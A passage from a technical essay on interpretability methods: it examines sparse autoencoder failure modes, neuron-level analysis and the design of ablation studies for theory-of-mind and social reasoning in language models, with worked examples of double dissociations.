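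But if the directions do overlap, the interference is systematic. If a "self" direction and an "other" direction have a cosine similarity of 0.1, for example, the overlap causes an error in nearly every conversation, whereas the same overlap with an unrelated feature would cause one only occasionally. Later layers can learn to correct a constant error. If researchers then remove the "other" direction, the correction remains and introduces an error into the model's information about itself.

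Training pushes SAEs in the opposite direction from the model. If two features usually occur together, an SAE can use one fewer latent by learning a single direction for the combination. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. Similarly, if characters in the training text who miss an event have usually left the room, an SAE might learn a single latent for "absent and unaware". That latent would be misleading for a character who stays in the room but looks away.

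Their theory also shows that an SAE can avoid such problems if the features occur in every possible combination and the directions don't overlap too much. They prove that under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations exactly and equally sparsely, and a smaller one would sometimes need at least twice as many active latents. The two-dimensional example doesn't meet these conditions because any two of its latents span the plane. Features for self and other may not meet them either. For instance, if the training text never separates the Assistant's role from the Assistant's polite style, an SAE can't identify the direction for each, however much of that text it is trained on.

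*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that models also use overlap to encode how concepts combine, such as the difference between a surprise on a birthday and a surprise in a diagnosis. This would matter for beliefs, which connect a person to a state of the world. Claflin trained a second network to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from its active latents, which reduced the error by 23%. However, about 95% of that improvement doesn't support the proposal, because it came from the network's linear part, which adds up the latents' separate contributions and can't represent interactions between them.

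### Splitting and absorption

A small SAE might have one latent for "someone is mistaken", while a larger one has separate latents for mistakes about where something is, who someone is and what someone wants. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. It makes the number of latents nearly meaningless as a measure of how much a model represents, since ten latents for other people's mistakes could be ten features or one feature split into ten.

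Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists but fails to activate in some of the cases it appears to cover. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg provide an example with spelling. They looked for a latent that is active on text beginning with "a", then checked separate groups of examples by their first two letters:

| Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents: general "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
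| 2,048 latents: general "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 latents: "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0.3% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of examples on which each latent is active. In the larger dictionary, the "ab" latent is active in place of the general latent on most "ab" cases, and other specific latents replace it on most "ap" and "as" cases. A general latent for mistaken characters could likewise remain active for a character who has the wrong name in mind but be inactive for Sally, because a latent for misplaced objects is active instead. Removing the general latent would then leave the answer about Sally unchanged, even if the model uses the general feature in her story.

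The reason is that an SAE can divide a general feature and a specific one between two latents in many ways. A false belief is also a belief, so whenever the feature for false beliefs is present, with value $z_F$ and direction $a_F$, the one for beliefs is present too, with value $z_B$ and direction $a_B$. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_B\,a_B + z_F\,a_F = (z_B + \lambda z_F)\,a_B + z_F\,(a_F - \lambda a_B)$$

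The left side is the model's own combination, and the right side is what the SAE might learn. If both features have a value of 1, three choices of $\lambda$ give:

| $\lambda$ | Value of the "belief" latent | Direction of the "false belief" latent | Units of belief left after removing "false belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $a_F$ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | $a_F - 0.5\,a_B$ | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0 | $a_F + a_B$ | 0 |

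All three rebuild the activation exactly, and the "false belief" latent is active in the same stories each time. The last row shows absorption, which a sparsity limit encourages because only one latent has to be active. In that case, removing the "false belief" latent also removes the model's representation that Anna believes anything. The resulting damage would be evidence about beliefs in general, although the latent's label mentions only false ones.

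Larger dictionaries may reverse some of this absorption. In the spelling example, the general "a" latent recovered most of its missing cases in the largest SAEs. The dip at middle dictionary sizes also disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest one. Absorption may therefore result partly from setting the limit on active latents too low, and researchers could check for it by repeating an ablation with a higher limit.

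### Dictionaries of different sizes and from different data

Merging related features, like splitting them, depends on the size of the dictionary. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE activated on mathematical transformations and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, the robots in the *Transformers* films. Its direction was roughly a combination of several directions that the largest SAE learned separately. A small SAE could similarly combine a character's false belief with a factual error in an encyclopedia, and the resulting latent would make it seem that the model treats them alike.

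Still, about 70% of the directions in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger ones. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but up to about half of a direction's squared length can still be perpendicular to its match. A latent could therefore count as stable even if the amounts of other features mixed into it differed considerably between SAEs.

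The training text matters more. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the highest figure was 15% and the median was 1%. So SAEs recover some structure that is shared across collections, but a social latent found with one training set may have no counterpart in an SAE trained on another. These tests used embedding models, and the figures could differ for the residual stream of a chat model.

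### Latents change with the seed, but subspaces recur

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, because training starts from random values set by a number called a seed. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when the seed changes. Common, clear features tend to be stable. Rare features and those that depend on context vary more, and these probably include any feature that represents one character's outdated belief.

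In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently SAEs learn the same latents. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. All the SAEs saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in their starting values. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

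The unstable latents had less effect on the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable ones still harmed the predictions much more.

This is reassuring if a social latent reappears with every seed, but less so if it doesn't, because predictions averaged over ordinary text are a poor test of a latent that matters only when a story contains a false belief. More training doesn't solve the problem either, since the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% even with ten billion tokens. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for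 TopK.

The individual unstable latents changed from one seed to the next, but they weren't simply noise. Together they covered much the same part of the residual stream, like the two pairs of directions that span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by taking the main directions among the unstable latents in one SAE and using them to describe those in another. These directions worked almost as well as the second SAE's own.

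An experiment with artificial data showed how this can happen. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them with unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, because SAEs trained with different seeds divided the plane differently.

The subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two sets of directions that each cover so much of the space would overlap considerably by chance. The close match between the leading directions is better evidence of a shared structure, but it isn't enough to identify a small, meaningful subspace that a researcher could label "other people". Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that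 different ways of dividing up a shared subspace may not explain every unstable latent.

In a study of social reasoning, it would make sense to train several SAEs and search each one with the same matched prompts. If the searches find different latents that span nearly the same subspace, that subspace is a better candidate for a social part than any one SAE's list of latents. The comparison should include equally large sets of other latents, because some overlap is expected by chance. For example, a subspace spanned by 400 latents in 4,096 dimensions would contain about 10% of an unrelated direction's squared length.

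Researchers can also use reproducibility to choose latents for a new dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, initialized a new SAE with the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. This method would help with features that different seeds recover consistently, but it could discard a rare social feature that most runs split in different ways.

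Li and colleagues found a subspace directly from matched prompts, so they did not have to choose among dictionaries. This approach works only for differences that researchers already know to look for.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties don't fit on a single direction, whatever the SAE. Consider the probability $p$ that a partner will cooperate, which can have any value from 0 to 1. A model could represent it as a point on a quarter of a circle:

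| Probability of cooperation | Position on the curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | (0, 1) |

Steering in a straight line from the first point to the last passes through (0.5, 0.5), which isn't on the curve. If later layers use the vector's length as a measure of confidence, this edit would change the model's confidence as well as its forecast. Projecting out the direction (0, 1) wouldn't remove the forecast, because the first coordinate still falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0 as the probability rises.

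An SAE might cover this curve with one latent each for low, medium and high probabilities. An SAE trained with another seed might use four latents with different boundaries. Both sets of latents would describe the curve well, though they would look quite different. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues, who argue that such variation is expected when a concept has several dimensions. Removing the "medium" latent would impair only forecasts near 50%, so researchers who tested only very predictable partners could wrongly conclude that the latent has no effect.

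In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues found curves of this kind. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and recorded the residual stream at layer 15. When they changed the average of the numbers but not their spread, the activations moved along a curve. Changing the spread produced another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds. In this paper, "belief" means the model's own estimate of the distribution, not a belief it attributes to a character.

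When Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line from one average to another, the model's estimate of the spread of the numbers also increased. When they followed the curve instead, its estimate of the average changed while its estimate of the spread stayed about the same. An edit can therefore separate the two estimates, but only if it follows the curve.

They also tried to build the whole surface of activations by adding a curve for the average to a curve for the spread. This worked near the point where they had measured both curves but got worse for more extreme combinations. Even in a task that involved only lists of numbers, two quantities that are easy to separate in theory didn't divide neatly into two additive parts. A model's estimates of what a partner knows and what the partner wants could be entangled in the same way, but we can't assume that they are, because a representation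 of another agent may have a different shape from a curve for the average of some numbers.

### The case for neurons

The difficulties with SAEs would matter less if a model's neurons divided it cleanly into parts. According to Arora and colleagues, much of the evidence against neurons came from comparisons that used the wrong values. An MLP first computes a value for each neuron, then mixes these values to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Many researchers had tested the coordinates of that vector. The neuron values are a more natural set of units because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing gives the coordinates of the mixed output a special role.

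Arora and colleagues tested this with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to continue with "does" rather than "do". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Using neuron values instead of MLP outputs made the necessary circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which is about as many units as SAEs needed. A belief task may need a larger circuit, since the model has to combine events from different sentences.

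Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and researchers didn't yet understand 2–4%. Cammarata thinks many neurons look mixed because they grow by extending an existing job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it.

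Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many specialised MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues set to zero the 92.2% of neurons with the weakest activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that short descriptions of neurons could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for our purposes, because a description such as "stories about mistaken people" could pass it without distinguishing Anna's belief from Ben's.

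In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Anyone dividing a large model's neurons into social and non-social ones would therefore have a great many to sort, even for a single token, though this doesn't show that the individual neurons are hard to understand.

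Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, add that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would make a social feature easier to follow through the network with neurons than with SAE latents, which are often active at only one layer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

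This evidence can hold even if the residual stream relies heavily on superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the MLP neurons of a well-trained model near its full capacity. Linsefors argues this partly on the grounds that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

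Even if every neuron had exactly one function, the neurons' output vectors would have to overlap. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and their outputs are added to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, which makes 112 vectors per dimension. Projecting out the vectors of a few hundred social neurons would therefore also remove part of other neurons' outputs.

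Switching the neurons off avoids that problem, because setting a neuron's value to zero removes exactly what it would have added to the stream, with no reconstruction error and no dependence on a seed. Researchers can therefore get stable lists and precise edits without needing perpendicular subspaces. However, looking only at neurons would miss the signal that outdated beliefs, photographs and code share in Qwen, because that signal came from attention heads.

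A neuron with one clear job may serve several kinds of reasoning. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Its output is easy to understand, but it isn't specific to religion or computing. Similarly, a neuron that adds "drawer" could do so when Anna believes the keys are in a drawer, when an old photograph shows them there, and when they really are there. Switching it off would then affect the answers in all three cases.

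## What ablation studies of social reasoning establish

One neuron or latent can contribute to several kinds of reasoning. If removing it lowers accuracy on false-belief stories, the drop is hard to interpret unless researchers also measure what else the removal harms and how removing other neurons or latents affects accuracy on the same stories.

### Computing a double dissociation

Suppose a researcher has one set of latents that seem to track beliefs and a control set that seem to track photographs, and removes each set in turn. These losses in accuracy are invented:

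| Latents removed | Loss on false beliefs | Loss on false photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "Social" latents | 30 points | 5 points |
| Control latents | 4 points | 32 points |

Belief stories aren't just more easily disrupted, because removing the control latents harmed photographs more. The interaction measures how much the effect of each removal depends on the task:

$$(30 - 4) - (5 - 32) = 26 + 27 = 53 \text{ points}$$

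General damage that lowers both task scores equally does not change the interaction. If removing the social latents had lowered both task scores by another 10 points, the losses would be 40 and 15 points, and the interaction would still be 53.

A double dissociation requires more than a large interaction, though. For each task, removing its own latents has to lower the score more than removing the other set does. Suppose removing the social latents lowered scores by 60 points on beliefs and 5 on photographs, and removing the control latents lowered them by 4 and 2. The interaction would again be (60 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 53, but neither removal lowers the photograph score much, so the photograph task might just be easier.

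Starting accuracy also limits how far a score can drop. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so a model that began at 55% on photographs could lose all its ability on them and drop only 5 points. Researchers should use tasks on which the model starts at about the same accuracy, well above chance.

A double dissociation shows that each task depends on something the other largely doesn't need, but the two tasks may still share much of their processing. For example, Qwen might use separate latents to encode that Alice missed the move and that a photograph is old, then pass both signals to the attention heads it uses for beliefs, photographs and code. Removing the separate latents could produce a double dissociation, even though removing the output of those shared heads would impair both tasks.

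### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

The main ablation studies of social reasoning remove coordinates of the residual stream, MLP neurons or individual weights, and don't use SAEs. Several use a localizer to choose what to remove. Brain researchers use this method to find regions that respond more to one kind of material than to another.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. Their social localizer compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. They averaged each coordinate of each layer's output over a story and computed

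$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{belief}} - \bar a_{\text{photo}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{belief}}^2/10 + s_{\text{photo}}^2/10}}$$

A coordinate that averages 3 on beliefs and 1 on photographs, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, has a $t$ of about 2.2. The researchers set the 1% of coordinates with the highest $t$ to zero and tested the language models on three collections of false-belief questions. For comparison, they did the same to the 1% with the lowest $t$ and to 15 random sets of the same size.

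Removing the top coordinates did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did, and sometimes removing the bottom coordinates lowered it more. The researchers also built a mathematics localizer by comparing hard sums with easy ones. On all three social benchmarks, removing the coordinates it selected lowered accuracy more than removing the social ones, the opposite of what a double dissociation requires. The researchers did not report how removing the social coordinates affected mathematics, so the interaction can't be calculated.

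The coordinates with the lowest $t$ values are more active on photographs than on beliefs. For example, a coordinate that averages 1 on beliefs and 3 on photographs has a $t$ of about −2.2. Jamaa and colleagues describe these bottom coordinates as the least involved in the task, but an uninvolved coordinate would have a $t$ close to zero. Some of the bottom coordinates may be very active on both kinds of story and could easily matter for following any story, so the result for them is less strange than it seems.

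The top set may also include coordinates that respond to people but have nothing to do with beliefs, since the photograph stories contained no people and such coordinates would rank highly. The method also always selects 1% of the coordinates, whether or not any of them track beliefs. Its failure is therefore good evidence against this way of finding social units, but it only weakly suggests that there are none.

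### Do social reasoning and pragmatics share units?

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether units found with social stories also support pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony.

The study used 20 models and eight localizers, based on 1,400 new stories and questions written by GPT-5. One set uses bargaining games. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to one euro and Ben rejects it. The social question is whether Ben thinks Nora is cheating, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. Both questions follow the same story, so its people, names and events can't explain a difference in activation between the two questions.

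The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the answer, kept at most 1% of the units and required each to pass a significance test. Their control set contained equally many units with $t$ values close to zero, which avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' bottom coordinates. These are the effects of removal, pooled over all models and localizers, with 95% intervals:

| Tasks | Drop after removing social units | Extra drop compared with control units |
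|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

The numbers come from a regression that normally measures differences in log odds. On that scale, a model that starts at 70% on social reasoning would fall to about 64.5% without the social units and to about 65.9% without the control units. Removing the control units, which don't distinguish social questions from others, would therefore do about three-quarters as much damage as removing the social units.

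The remaining effect is small but consistent with shared units, though what those units do is less clear. The drop on general language tests was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, so there was no clear loss. The researchers had predicted that performance would drop more on pragmatics than on general language, but the interval for that difference also includes zero. In further tests, removing the social units harmed entity tracking, such as following which object is in which box, about as much as it harmed social reasoning. The shared units may therefore track people and things in a text, with no special role in representing minds.

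Only the localizers based on false beliefs and bargaining games selected units that mattered more than the control units. The communication localizer did not, although it should have been the most relevant to pragmatics.

Across 48 models, accuracy on social reasoning correlated with accuracy on pragmatics (0.68). Social accuracy also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than scores on general language tests did. These results are consistent with shared units, but they would also occur if larger or better-trained models were better at both.

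The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, removing the control units produced much of the performance drop that removing the target units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 100 stories per condition, compared with ten for Jamaa and colleagues, as well as a better control set and many more results to pool, so they could detect an effect of about one percentage point. Jamaa and colleagues compared accuracies across 11 models and would probably have missed an effect that small. Only Jamaa and colleagues tested mathematics units.

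### Neurons chosen by their effect on the answer

A unit can respond strongly to a story without affecting the answer. In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead chose neurons by their estimated effect. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task had matched prompts with different answers, such as whether Ali feels "joyful" after winning a competition or "sad" after losing it. They gave each MLP neuron the score

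$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $L$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. If a neuron's value is 3 after Ali wins and 1 after he loses, and each extra unit raises the logit difference by 0.5, its score is 1. This method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of every neuron without a separate experiment for each.

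For each task, the researchers replaced the values of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from the alternative prompts and measured accuracy on every other task. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results.

| Domain of the chosen neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
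| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Performance on each domain's tasks also fell most when the researchers removed that domain's neurons rather than another domain's. This is close to a double dissociation between domains, and it is the strongest evidence so far that models process social material partly with separate neurons. Physical reasoning is the most useful comparison, because its tasks also describe everyday situations.

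Of the four domains, social reasoning shows the weakest effect. Han and colleagues' headline figure is an average drop of 25.9% within domains, but this comes mostly from formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Social reasoning has nine tasks and 72 pairs.

Only two of the nine social tasks concern beliefs or goals. Three concern emotions, and the rest concern relationships and norms. A neuron that makes "joyful" more likely could support all three emotion tasks without representing anyone's state of mind. If removal caused a drop of 60% in each of the six pairs of emotion tasks (counting both directions), those pairs alone would contribute 5 of the average's 7.9 percentage points. The average therefore doesn't show whether neurons that matter for emotions also matter for beliefs.

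Han and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the domains differ mainly in vocabulary. First, GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and it shows a division between language and everything else but not among the three kinds of reasoning. Second, the similarity of the tasks' prompts did not fully explain the overlap between their neurons. These controls make it unlikely that shared vocabulary explains the whole pattern, though GPT-2 differs from the larger models in much more than its ability to reason.

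Han and colleagues found that social and formal tasks, including code, mostly use different neurons. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, beliefs and code shared attention heads. Both results can be right, because Han and colleagues examined only neurons. In their code tasks, the model also only had to give the output of simple functions, without deciding whether a copied list was out of date.

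### A few weights and the position of words

Changing a tiny number of weights causes some of the most severe damage to social reasoning. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the average squared gradient to estimate how much each weight affects a model's loss on social stories. They excluded weights that were also important for predicting ordinary web text, then set the remaining top-ranked weights to the average value of the other weights in the same matrix.

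Changing at most 0.005% of the weights in 14 models lowered average accuracy on the social benchmark from about 57% to 46%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. According to a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, the work shows how models use built-in patterns to form internal "beliefs".

The benchmark makes it possible to check whether the damage was specific to false beliefs. It has two kinds of false-belief story and six kinds of control, in which, for instance, the character sees the object move or somebody tells them about it. Averaging the published scores separately for the two groups gives these changes:

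| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief controls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −31.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −37.5 points | −10.2 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 points | −22.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +19.3 points | −6.6 points |
| Average of all 14 models | −8.7 points | −12.7 points |

Overall, the models lost more accuracy on the controls than on false beliefs, as did nine of the 14 individually. Taken alone, the two Llama models in the table would look like good evidence for a selective loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even improved on false beliefs, perhaps because it originally got only 14.5% of them right, which a damaged model can beat by answering more randomly.

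True-belief stories still involve a character's mind, so this comparison alone can't rule out damage to social reasoning in general. But the changed models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, which requires no understanding of minds, and at most of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues also tried 25 different numbers of weights for each model and reported the one that lowered the social score most, which exaggerates the social effect.

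Their own explanation is based on word position. Most of the models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of values in an attention head's queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query pair and a key pair are identical before rotation, have length one, and rotate by $\omega$ per token, they contribute $\cos(n\omega)$ to the dot product at a distance of $n$ tokens. Over ten tokens, this contribution falls from 1 to 0.54 if $\omega$ is 0.1 radians, but hardly changes if $\omega$ is 0.001. Models tend to have especially large activations at a few of these rotation speeds, and the sensitive weights are concentrated there.

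Changing those weights also disturbed attention sinks. Many heads attend mostly to the first token when they have nothing useful to retrieve, and the change moved some of this attention to irrelevant tokens. In one layer, more than 30% of the sinks shifted. A model with this problem would have trouble finding where Sally left her marble, but also where the marble is now or the next word of a passage it is copying.

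Jamba, which doesn't use rotary position embedding, had no comparable set of weights. Its average score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. This fits the explanation, but Jamba's architecture is so different that position embedding may not be the reason.

### An agent with a built-in self-model

A system that definitely has a separate part can show what a successful ablation looks like. For *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small agents that move around a grid, see a faint cue, and report which of two types it was and how confident they are. Each agent has a four-slot memory workspace and a self-model, a module that summarises the workspace, the agent's other internal activity and its intended action.

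Phua measured confidence with the AUROC, the probability that an agent is more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen incorrect one. Uninformative confidence gives 0.5. These are averages over 20 agents trained from different seeds:

| Agent | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 88.5% | 0.92 |
| Self-model removed | 88.2% | 0.50 |

The result follows from how Phua connected the parts. The module that produces the confidence judgement reads only from the self-model, while the one that selects actions reads from the workspace. Replacing the self-model's output with zeros gives the confidence module the same input every time, so it outputs nearly the same confidence, about 0.54. The experiment can't show that networks develop self-models on their own, but it is a good positive control because the correct answer is known in advance.

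The predicted pattern is a single dissociation, although Phua calls it a double one. A double dissociation would also require a removal that harms accuracy but spares confidence. Removing the workspace reduced confidence to chance as well (an AUROC of 0.49), because the self-model had little left to monitor. In a separate memory task, agents without a workspace never got both of their reports right. The self-model therefore depends on the workspace, while the agent can act without the self-model. This dependence can prevent a double dissociation even when the two parts are physically separate.

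These agents could also test SAEs. Researchers could combine the workspace and self-model activations into one vector, mix them with a random rotation and train an SAE on the result. Removing the right latents and then undoing the rotation should reproduce the numbers in the table. If the SAE's latents mixed the two parts, accuracy would fall too. A method that failed here would be unlikely to find a self-model in a language model, where nobody knows the right answer.

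### What follows from each outcome

Now suppose researchers remove a set of social latents from a language model and compare the effect with that of removing matched random latents. These are invented losses for four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Beliefs | Photographs | Beliefs, after removing random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective loss | 30 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| General loss | 30 points | 28 points | 3 points |
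| No loss | 1 point | 0 points | 1 point |
| Equal loss from random removal | 30 points | 5 points | 29 points |

A selective loss shows that the model's answers about beliefs depend on those latents more than its answers about photographs do. It doesn't establish what the latents represent, which might be that Alice is mistaken or only that the text is about a person. Hu and colleagues describe how temporarily silencing one brain area in a zebra finch immediately stops it singing properly, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing seems to disrupt other areas that could have functioned without it.

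To test a latent's role, researchers should predict what removing it will change besides the model's answer. If the latent carries the information that Alice missed the move, removing it should also make Qwen's later attention heads attend to the truck's current location instead of its old one. If the answer changes but the attention doesn't, the latent probably works in some other way.

A general loss might mean that the latents belong to a mechanism that handles any outdated record, or that removing them damaged the model's ability to read. Stories in which nothing is out of date can distinguish these possibilities. If the model still answers questions about these stories correctly but gives the current location for both false beliefs and old photographs, it has lost something specific to outdated records. If it also fails at copying text, as Wu and colleagues' models did, the damage is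 broader. Removing J-space directions from Claude is an intermediate case, since it made descriptions of both Claude's own experience and other people's more mechanical but left them fluent.

An ablation that doesn't reduce accuracy is the hardest to interpret, because other components may have compensated or the SAE may have left part of the feature in its reconstruction error. If a new probe trained on the edited activations can still detect who is mistaken, the removal was incomplete. The sample also has to be large enough to detect a small effect. Suppose that in 400 stories, removing the feature turns 24 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 4. That rules out a loss of 30 points but not a small contribution like the one Tsvilodub and colleagues found.

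If removing random latents does as much harm, there is no evidence that the social latents are special. In the invented example, belief stories may be easy to disrupt. Researchers need to test many random sets, because a single set might happen to include important latents. Suppose removing each of 20 random sets lowers the score by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A 30-point drop from removing the social latents is then more than three standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is 15, several of the random sets may do nearly as much harm as the social latents.

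### A decisive test with SAEs

To show that a model has a separable set of social latents, researchers would need to combine controls that existing studies have used only separately. They could first choose belief latents from stories in which an object moves while someone is away, and photograph latents from stories in which it moves after someone takes a picture. The two groups should have the same number of latents and similar overall activity. The researchers should then settle on the latents, the layer and the size of the edit before looking at any test results.

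The test stories should come from different families. Someone could trust a wrong label on a bag, miss a message about a changed meeting place or believe a lie. A latent that only responds to people leaving rooms would fail on these. The photograph tests should also change, for example to old maps and printed timetables. These are the main comparisons:

| Test | Expected effect of removing belief latents | What it helps rule out |
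|---|---|---|
| False beliefs in new kinds of story | answers shift towards reality | latents tied to one plot |
| True beliefs in the same stories | little change | general damage to answers about people |
| Outdated photographs, maps and signs | little change | a mechanism for any outdated record |
| Copied lists in Python | little change | the same mechanism outside ordinary language |
| Factual questions about the belief stories | little change | latents for people, names or events |

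Removing the photograph latents should have the reverse effect, with large losses on photographs and small ones on beliefs. Without this result, the ablations would show only a single dissociation. The Python programs are a useful further control, but they differ from belief stories in so many ways that removing a latent could hurt performance on the stories and not the programs just because the latent responds to English prose. Factual questions about the same story, such as how much money Ben ends up with, are a much stricter control.

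The researchers should repeat the procedure at several layers and with several SAEs trained from different seeds. Five seeds might give interactions of 53, 48, 55, 50 and 46 points. If they instead gave 53, 4, −2, 7 and 1, the first result would probably reflect how that SAE happened to divide up the activations. Individual latents needn't match across seeds, but removing the ones selected in each SAE should have similar effects. A result at only one layer could be real, since a model may use the information only briefly, but the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the layer using the original stories and confirm the result on the new ones.

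Steering tests the belief latents in a different way. In a story where Alice watches the truck move, the researchers would set these latents to the values they usually have when she misses the move, keeping them within their natural range. The model's prediction of Alice's answer should then change from the new street to the old one. The same edit shouldn't make the model misdate a photograph or place the truck itself on the old street. If removing the latents has an effect but steering them doesn't, the evidence is weaker than if both tests succeed.

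Given the results from Qwen, latents at the words describing what Alice can see are better candidates than latents at the final token. If these earlier latents also failed the photograph comparison, in tests that used several seeds and reliably detected a planted feature, that would be substantial evidence against a separable social part that SAEs can find. It would not rule out a social part that depends on curved representations or on patterns across many tokens.

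Even if a model has a separate set of latents for beliefs, the same set could serve its beliefs about itself and other people's beliefs. The test would therefore need to cover two more abilities, recognising the model's own messages and reporting injected concepts, and remove a separate set of latents for each. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to expect that these abilities are separate from reasoning about others. It found that in three chat models, the tendency to claim a mind was separable from the ability to reason about other minds. But a model's claims about itself can change without affecting its internal marker for the Assistant's role or its ability to detect an injection, so only direct tests of those abilities could show whether they have their own latents.
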